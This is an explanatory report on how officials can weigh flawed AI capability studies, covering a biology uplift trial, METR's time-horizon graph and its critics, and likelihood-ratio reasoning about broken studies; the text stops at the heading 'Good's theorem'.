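# Acting on flawed studies of AI capabilities

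## Why do officials have to decide on weak studies of AI?

A capability study tries to measure what an AI system can do, or what it can help a person do. AI companies use these studies when deciding whether to release a new model and with what safeguards, and governments use them when writing rules for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of research that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call some of the decisions that rest partly on these tests highly consequential. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

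### The main kinds of study

The most common kind of study is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. Researchers give the problems to a model, count the final answers that exactly match the correct ones, and treat the score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Because a benchmark needs no human participants, researchers can repeat it on every new model.

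An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

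In an expert assessment, researchers ask knowledgeable people for their judgement. In a companion survey to the biology trial, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both groups' success and expected a large benefit that did not appear.

The last kind is the extrapolated trend, which extends a line through past measurements into the future. The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability. Bengio and colleagues cite a time horizon of 30 minutes for software tasks at 80% success, doubling about every seven months. If that pace held, they write, AI systems would complete tasks that take humans several days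 by 2030.

### Six ways a study can fail

An official who hears only that a study is "weak" does not know what to do with it, because the remedy depends on the flaw.

Noise is random error, and it shrinks as researchers collect more data. The biology trial had a lot of it, because only nine people in the whole study finished the core sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at those rates 150 participants would have been enough. To reduce the noise, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Readers of benchmarks often cannot tell how noisy the results are. *Measuring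 what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bias is systematic error, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. METR's trials with software developers are an example. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The second began in August 2025 with newer tools. Returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. But METR (2026) no longer trusted the measurement, because some developers had refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back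 tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Doubling the number of participants would have narrowed the intervals but left the bias in place. Officials can still use a biased result if they know the likely direction of the bias. METR judges that the study probably understates the speedup, so an official can treat the result as a likely lower bound while METR changes the design.

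Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model that does well on them may still fail with larger numbers, so a high score is poor evidence of general mathematical ability. Models may also have met the test questions in training, so the score may partly reflect memory. Just over half (53.4%) of the benchmark articles in the review offered any evidence of construct validity. When construct validity is poor, an official can still use the score, but to support a narrower claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same rule to uplift studies: if the outcome measure is a bad proxy, the study may show that scores rose with AI, but it cannot show that people became more capable.

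A result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions of the study. The biology trial took place in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, and most of the participants were undergraduates. They did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project, and their AI models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests. All this made their work easier than it would be for a real novice with bad intentions. But they were beginners, many with little practice using AI, and a more skilled user might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. An official relying on a study with this flaw has to compare its participants and setting with those the decision concerns. Another study in the same laboratory would help little.

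Studies of AI lose external validity unusually quickly because the systems change so fast. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, they found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing by about four points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of their tests, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and whose models have a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. About half of all abstracts framed their conclusions in terms of "AI" as a whole. Officials who use an old study need to adjust for its age. A newer model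 can very probably do a task that an older one could, but only a new test will show whether it can do a task that the older one failed.

Finally, some studies rest on data that nobody should trust. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper on AI and scientific discovery that drew wide attention. MIT reviewed it confidentially early in 2025 and announced on 16 May, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". By then official publications had already referred to the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists, among others, a US Congressional Research Service report of 27 March and a European Central Bank publication of 1 April. Larger samples and careful adjustment cannot fix such a study. The only sensible response is to drop it and any conclusion that depended on it,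 but officials can do so only once someone has found the problem.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials have to decide on weak studies because waiting for better ones is also risky. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to AI's risks.

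One of the report's examples shows how early action can go wrong. Some rules decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not capture. The danger of waiting is harder to illustrate because the worst potential harms have not happened.

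The speed of the technology is one cause of the dilemma. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models private, and competition gives them reasons to release quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma and its causes but make no specific policy recommendations, and their evidence stops before December 2025. People still disagree about how much proof a government should demand before it regulates.

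The biology trial shows how quickly a careful study goes out of date. It began on 26 June 2025 with the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Two newer models came out during the trial, and participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and designing the study had taken additional time. By then, the three companies had released at least four leading models since the trial began, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Bengio and colleagues list among the models of late 2025. By May 2026, according to Gringras and Salahshoor, the frontier models were GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

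In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) estimate that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while a newer family of models supersedes an older one in six to nine months. At that rate, a family can be superseded one to four times before a single trial is published. In their survey of 11,628 medical publications, the median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the figure was three months.

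The slowness of careful research explains only part of that delay. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials that used a family still in development tested models no older than those in other kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials. Researchers could therefore remove some of the delay by choosing newer models when they register a trial, or by allowing for replacements, as the biology trial did when it gave participants newer models partway through. But changing models makes it unclear exactly which one the result describes. For this reason, the guidelines for randomised trials count a model update during a study as a threat to its validity and advise researchers to keep the same version, which makes the finding clearer but means it will be out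 of date sooner.

Lawmaking adds further delay because major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A study that was current when work on a bill began may describe models that are several generations old by the time the law applies.

### Prior beliefs and likelihood ratios

If officials must use imperfect studies, they need a way to judge how much each study should change their beliefs. Two ideas from probability theory help. A prior belief is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the study. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the study's result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and should leave beliefs unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

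Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI raises the share of novices who complete the core sequence in the biology trial from about 7% to about 12%, which would roughly double their odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so it had about a 64% chance of missing it. If AI gave no help at all, a trial with the customary 5% rate of false alarms would have had a 95% chance of finding no significant difference. The trial found no significant difference, so the likelihood ratio is 64 divided by 95, or about 0.67. Multiplying the official's even prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.67 to 1, so the official's belief falls from 50% to about 40%.

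A larger effect comes out differently. Had AI tripled the odds, bringing the success rate to about 17%, the trial would have had a 73% chance of noticing. The ratio is then 27 divided by 95, or 0.28, and a belief of 50% falls to about 22%. The same finding of "no significant difference" is thus weak evidence against a modest effect and much better evidence against a large one. (The calculation ignores the fact that the AI group did slightly worse, which would lower both beliefs further.)

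Flaws matter because they change this ratio. Noise usually moves it towards 1. A bias towards positive results makes a positive result less informative, because it was likely anyway, but can make a negative result more informative. If someone invented the data without regard to the truth, the ratio is 1.

People disagree about what officials should do with a flawed study. Some would give a seriously flawed study no weight, which means setting its likelihood ratio at 1 and keeping the prior estimate. Others would move the estimate part of the way towards the study's result, and less far the worse the flaws are. Still others think the stakes should determine how much evidence is enough, so a finding too weak to justify an expensive ban might justify a cheap precaution against a catastrophe. Several AI developers took such a precaution in 2025 by adding safeguards to new models because their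 tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

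## How flawed is the best-known measure of AI progress, and what survives its critics?

In March 2025 METR published a graph that many people now use to judge how fast AI is improving. It plots each AI model's time horizon at 50% success against the model's release date. Between 2019 and early 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Critics have found fault with nearly every part of the study, from the people METR timed to the trend line it fitted, and METR has conceded several of their points. Most of the faults make the horizon of any single model unreliable but affect the estimated long-run growth rate much less.

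### How METR gets from tasks to a trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses about 170 tasks, most of them in software. According to Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds; 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between about a minute and 30 hours; and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Every task comes with instructions, and the result is automatically marked as a success or a failure.

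METR then timed skilled professionals, whom it paid to do the tasks. For each task, it set aside the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody had tried or finished a task, a researcher estimated how long it would take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the larger set METR adopted in January 2026.

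Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight in the newer set. METR assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they get longer for people, and it fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. The formula in a technical note by METR simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, imply a horizon of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 80% for a task of 70 minutes, 50% for one of 12 hours and 40% for one of 24 hours. The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and the model is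 usually much faster.

METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is a finding and not an assumption of the method.

### Who relies on the graph

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, bases its projection for 2030 on time horizons. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, describes METR's chart as a key reference for that report. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, and they count Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders among its advocates.

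Forecasters use it more directly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's tasks the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) used changes in the doubling time to revise a forecast of when AI would match people across most work. The doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes predictions for 2026 that started from the same trend.

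A projection to 2030 depends mainly on the slope of the graph's line, while a claim that a particular model can now do a day's work depends on the height of one point and on whether METR's tasks resemble that work.

### Witkin's case against the human times

Witkin published the best-known critique in January 2026. Its main target is the human times, since every horizon on the graph depends on them.

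METR's sample is small, with 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and the same person often did several tasks. The sample is also unrepresentative, because METR found most of the engineers through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded them for working slowly. Only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed, so most participants could expect to earn more by taking longer.

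The people METR hired for its timings were also often new to the kind of work they were doing. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also timed people on real problems from its own software. The engineers who maintained that software were five to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. Witkin gives the example of a task that took a hired engineer five hours and might take someone with the right experience one hour. A model that completes the task is credited with five hours of work on the graph, even though it has replaced only one hour of expert work.

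Witkin also objects to the tasks and the error bars. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which may have been in the models' training data. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. METR's error bars show how the results would vary with a different selection of tasks, but don't account for uncertainty in the human times. Witkin concludes that readers should discard the graph.

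Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, published a note for METR in the same month. Kwa agrees that people overstate the precision of the horizons, that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, and that the tasks differ from real work in many ways. Kwa still defends the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, and a straight-line projection in which AI reaches a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

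### What wrong human times do to the slope

If METR overstated every human time by the same factor, the whole line would move down but its slope would not change. For example, if every task really takes a competent person a tenth of the recorded time, every horizon shrinks tenfold. That is about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon about 23 months later than the graph suggests.

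Witkin answers that the errors are probably not uniform. The times for very short tasks cannot fall much, but specialists might finish the long ones far faster than METR's recruits did. Correcting the times would then shorten the long tasks more than the short ones and make the trend line less steep. Kwa replies that the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much.

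Suppose METR timed the shortest tasks correctly but overstated the longest by a factor of five, the lower end of the gap between its hired engineers and the maintainers. Suppose also that the error grows evenly in between, on a logarithmic scale. The longest tasks would then really be 2,000 times as long as the shortest, and by a rough calculation, a doubling time of seven months would become 8.5 months. If the longest tasks were overstated by a factor of 18, it would become about ten months. That is a bigger change than Kwa's reply suggests, but horizons would still more than double every year.

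Other errors have the opposite effect. Time spent reading instructions inflates the length of a ten-minute task by a much larger proportion than that of a ten-hour one. Without that reading time, the short tasks would be shorter, the range of task lengths wider and the line steeper.

The most direct test, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The error bars on individual horizons widened by 14%, so Witkin was right that METR had left out some uncertainty, but the random part of it was small. Bias mattered more, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

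The same reanalysis found an error that makes AI look less capable. METR discards failed human attempts, yet someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR biased its results by giving the harder tasks to its stronger engineers. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they would for a typical participant, and the true line is steeper than the published one. Only METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for them.

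### How far off a single horizon can be

The horizon of an individual model is much less certain than the slope. When Kwa wrote, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

In March 2026 another note from METR showed how much the horizon estimates depend on the analyst. Until 3 March, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty term that made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

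A stranger problem is that, because of the curve's shape, failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that would take a person a few seconds. The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on such tasks, so fitting them flattens the whole curve and pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

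Errors in the human times have a similar effect at the top of the range. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Overestimating a task's length moves it up the range, so the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

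In the note, METR also tested Witkin's worry about public solutions by recalculating the horizons without the tasks it had made public. Most changed by 5% to 10%, some of them upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which it had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the model is just good at tasks of that type. If so, the result shows how much a few tasks can change a score. The test does not fully answer Witkin, because some tasks with solutions online may have stayed in. METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its newer set as public, a smaller share than Witkin's third.

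Most of these corrections lower the time horizons, but counting failed human attempts raises them. Nearly all the corrected estimates stay within METR's published error bars. An official who sees "12 hours" should probably read it as anywhere from five hours to a few days.

### Running out of long tasks

The benchmark became less precise as models improved because it had few tasks hard enough to separate the best of them. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). On 29 January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. With this set, the upper end of the error bar for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

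The improvement did not last long. A few weeks later METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the old version of the graph, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours". METR could not have used the graph to tell whether the next models were twice as capable or ten times as capable.

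On 20 November 2026 METR replaced the old set of tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

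That result is higher than Cotra forecast. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for a recent speed-up, and put the chance of anything above about 40 at one in five. If a working week is 40 hours, the models reached that level a month before the year ended. Kwa's projection of a one-month horizon in 2030 now looks late too. Going from 40 hours to a working month of 167 takes about two doublings, or seven months at the new pace and 14 at the old one, so it would happen in 2027 or early 2028. METR has since changed the tasks, so the comparison is loose. Still, people who trusted the original trend were wrong mainly because AI improved faster than it implied.

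### Has progress sped up, and will it continue?

The evidence is weaker for this speed-up than for the long-run trend. The long-run trend covers tasks that take from seconds to many hours, so no single group of tasks can distort it much. A change in the past year or two depends on the longest tasks, and METR has mostly estimated, rather than measured, how long those take humans. Kwa's note reports this concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR.

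At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. Suppose METR's time estimates for the longest tasks are on average double the true values, while its times for the tasks that mattered a year earlier are about right. Then one of those doublings isn't real, and the true doubling time is a little over five months. That would still be faster than the original trend's seven months, but the same error would hardly change the original trend because it would be spread over six years.

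Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, offers another explanation for part of the speed-up. METR's tasks come from separate collections joined end to end, and the trend bends upwards in 2024, at about the point where the best models had mastered the tasks of a few seconds and were moving on to HCAST. A long task is a chain of small steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time. The same small improvement therefore raises success much more on long tasks than on short ones, so steady progress could look like acceleration. This could account for a bend in 2024, but it explains less well why doubling times kept falling in 2025 and 2026, when the leading models were already well past the join.

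Predicting future progress is harder still. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fits four growth curves to the data. All four fit past progress about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

In one hypothetical scenario, the horizon doubles every four months from now on. In another, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the horizon has grown eightfold in the first scenario and about tenfold in the second, and METR's error bars are far too wide to distinguish these results. After two years, it has grown 64-fold in the first and more than 400-fold in the second, where it becomes infinite after 40 months.

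Forecasts that depend on this choice can move by decades. In the AI Futures Project's model, one number sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Kwa notes that changing this number alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

The relationship between task length and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model can go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one without improving very much. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is the same tenfold increase but takes a much larger improvement. The tasks measured so far take at most 30 hours, and they see no reason why tasks of weeks or months should continue the pattern. Difficulty may level off again as tasks get longer,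 or it may rise steeply.

### Software tests and real work

This arithmetic is of no use to officials if METR's tasks are too unlike the work they care about, a problem Kwa openly acknowledges. When METR applied its method to other fields in a follow-up, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. A reader who replied to Witkin took the follow-up as evidence that the exponential trend extends beyond software. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin answered that the studies share too many flaws to corroborate each other. He said that annotators guessed many of the times humans would need for the tasks, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of these tests.

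AI is likely to improve faster at software and mathematics than at other work because a computer can check the answers automatically, so developers can train a model by letting it try millions of problems and rewarding its successes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's tasks also need automatic marking, so they favour the kind of work for which developers can train models most easily.

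METR's November 2026 update tried to correct for this with tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but METR ran them on the same generation of models as the one behind its working-week horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a similar result when its researcher Kelly Hong tested six leading models on real office tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

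In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how well their models do on tasks inside the companies. Naam estimated METR-style horizons for the same models and found them 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, all at 80% success. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours. The companies' figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

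The horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolations from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Employees may also give their models some tasks that no one could complete, as Naam's critics objected. Neither point alone seems likely to explain a factor of 30. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict. This is limited evidence, since it covers only four months at one company. But if the pattern holds, the slope of the graph, which survives most of Witkin's objections, would be a poor guide to progress on everyday work.

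Even where the tasks are similar, a horizon does not show which jobs AI can take over. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours fails half of all eight-hour tasks, and someone has to find out which ones. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the marking.

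### The problem of units

Lewis raises a more basic problem, which a larger and better version of the study would not fix. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one advance was bigger than another, you need an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of the thing you are measuring. Degrees Celsius do this for temperature. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but nobody would say 50% better. Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability is like the maths test in that it can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are.

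Lewis argues that time horizons have the same problem, even though an hour is a fixed unit. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719. If capability rises in proportion to the horizon, this 426-minute step was a greater advance than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

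Lewis argues that the time people need for a task rises steeply as it gets harder for them. A child might take minutes over a multiplication that an adult does in a second, but we don't conclude that the adult is hundreds of times more capable. Similarly, a good amateur might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an afternoon. If difficulty works this way, steady improvement in an AI system will produce exponential growth in its time horizon. The scores fit this account. The horizon doubles with about every six percentage points gained on METR's whole set of tasks, so a graph of plain scores shows the same models improving along roughly straight lines.

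Both graphs are accurate, and which one an official should use depends on the decision. For estimating how much human labour a model could replace, hours of human work are the natural unit and the exponential curve is the relevant one, though the doubts about whether the tasks resemble the job still apply. Neither graph can show whether AI is becoming dangerous at an increasing rate, because a small gain in score may matter enormously for one kind of harm and not at all for another. A rule that takes effect when a model first completes a particular kind of task avoids this problem, because it depends only on how models rank, not on how far apart they are.

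### Which claims the graph supports

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, the length of software task that leading models can complete has grown exponentially, doubling at least about once a year | Well supported | The doubling time moved by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the human times, and even large errors in the long tasks would leave it at around ten months |
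| A model with a much longer horizon is better at tasks like METR's than one with a much shorter horizon | Well supported | The order of the models does not depend on exact human times or on an interval scale |
| The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four or less | Weakly supported | The change depends on long tasks whose human times METR mostly estimated |
| A particular leading model has a horizon of 12 hours | Weakly supported | The error bars run from about five hours to 66, and bias in the human times could move the figure further |
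| AI will reach a horizon of one working month in 2027 or 2028 | Weakly supported | Past forecasts from the trend were too low, but curves that fit the past equally well disagree about the future |
| AI can take over any work that takes a person less time than the horizon | Unsupported | The models fail half of the tasks at that length, and they do much worse on work that needs judgement |
| AI in general becomes twice as capable every few months | Unsupported | The tasks are mostly software, and twice the horizon does not mean twice the capability |

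## Should a badly flawed study count for nothing?

Witkin wants people to ignore METR's graph, not just discount it. His advice is to "cut one's losses" and look for better information. In the comments at Transformer, a reader objected that the graph clearly contains some signal, so the right update is not zero. Witkin replied, "I am in fact claiming that the proper update is zero."

### The argument for zero

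One of the three premises of Witkin's argument is that nobody knows the size or direction of the errors. If METR's human times were all three times too long, anyone could divide by three. But slow participants, leaked solutions and unrealistic tasks distort the results by different amounts, and Witkin thinks these flaws compound unpredictably, which would make any correction a guess. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. METR gave GPT-4 a time horizon of four minutes. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus argues that other reasonable sets of tasks could have put it at 30 seconds or 20 minutes, and that nobody can base predictions on such an arbitrary scale.

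Another premise is that similar studies share their errors, so their agreement proves little. The third is that readers tend to drop the caveats. METR's paper lists many of its own limitations, but METR's public summary refers simply to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". One of Witkin's commenters complained that people often cite the graph without mentioning that it shows a 50% success rate.

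The reader who objected wanted critics to write down how far they expect the trend to hold outside software, so that later studies could test those predictions. Even some people who dislike the hype think the graph deserves some weight. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacks the excitement around the study but counts the result among the very few in recent years that made advanced AI seem closer.

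Witkin also concedes that the graph is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, but adds that "we already knew that". This is a different reason for not updating, because it could apply even to a sound study. Someone who is already 99% sure of a claim will move by less than one percentage point on seeing a result that is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The disagreement is about how fast AI is improving, which Witkin thinks the graph is too noisy to show.

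### When a result carries no information

A study's result deserves no weight only if it was equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Few flawed studies meet that condition.

Suppose a sound study would report fast progress with probability 0.9 if progress really is fast, and 0.2 if it is slow. A broken study would report fast progress with probability 0.8 either way. An official thinks there is a 70% chance that the study is broken, and it reports fast progress. The probability of that report is

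- if progress is fast: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83
- if progress is slow: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

The likelihood ratio is 0.83 divided by 0.62, or about 1.34. An official who started at 50% should now be about 57% confident that progress is fast. The result depends on how likely the study is to be broken:

| Chance that the study is broken | Likelihood ratio | Belief in fast progress, starting from 50% |
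|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 70% | 1.34 | 57% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

If the study is 90% likely to be broken, Witkin is right for most practical purposes, since two percentage points would change few decisions. But he would need to be that sure that its result has no connection with the truth, which is what "broken" means here. A study can have many serious flaws and still be more likely to report fast progress when progress is fast.

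If a study has a 70% chance of being broken, the ratio falls to exactly 1 only if broken studies report fast progress more often when progress is slow (say, 90% of the time) than when it is fast (60%). This could happen if companies trained harder for the tests whenever real progress stalled, but a critic would need evidence that this happens.

The same study is more informative when it reports slow progress, because a broken study would rarely report that. The probability of such a report is 0.17 if progress is fast and 0.38 if it is slow, so the official's belief that progress is fast should drop from 50% to 31%. Someone who had decided in advance to ignore the study would miss this evidence.

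The premise about shared errors is stronger. Suppose three studies like this all report fast progress. If each is sound or broken independently of the others, their ratios multiply to 2.4 and the official's belief rises to 71%. If they share a design, so that all three are sound or all three are broken, the ratio is only 1.6 and the belief rises to 62%. Three benchmarks with the same faults are therefore much weaker evidence than three different ones, but no weaker than one alone.

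Researchers can also measure some shared errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, models try to fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check the fixes. In March 2026 METR reported that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass. An official can therefore roughly halve a high score on this benchmark instead of ignoring it. This corrects the level of the scores but doesn't show whether the trend is too steep.

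### Good's theorem

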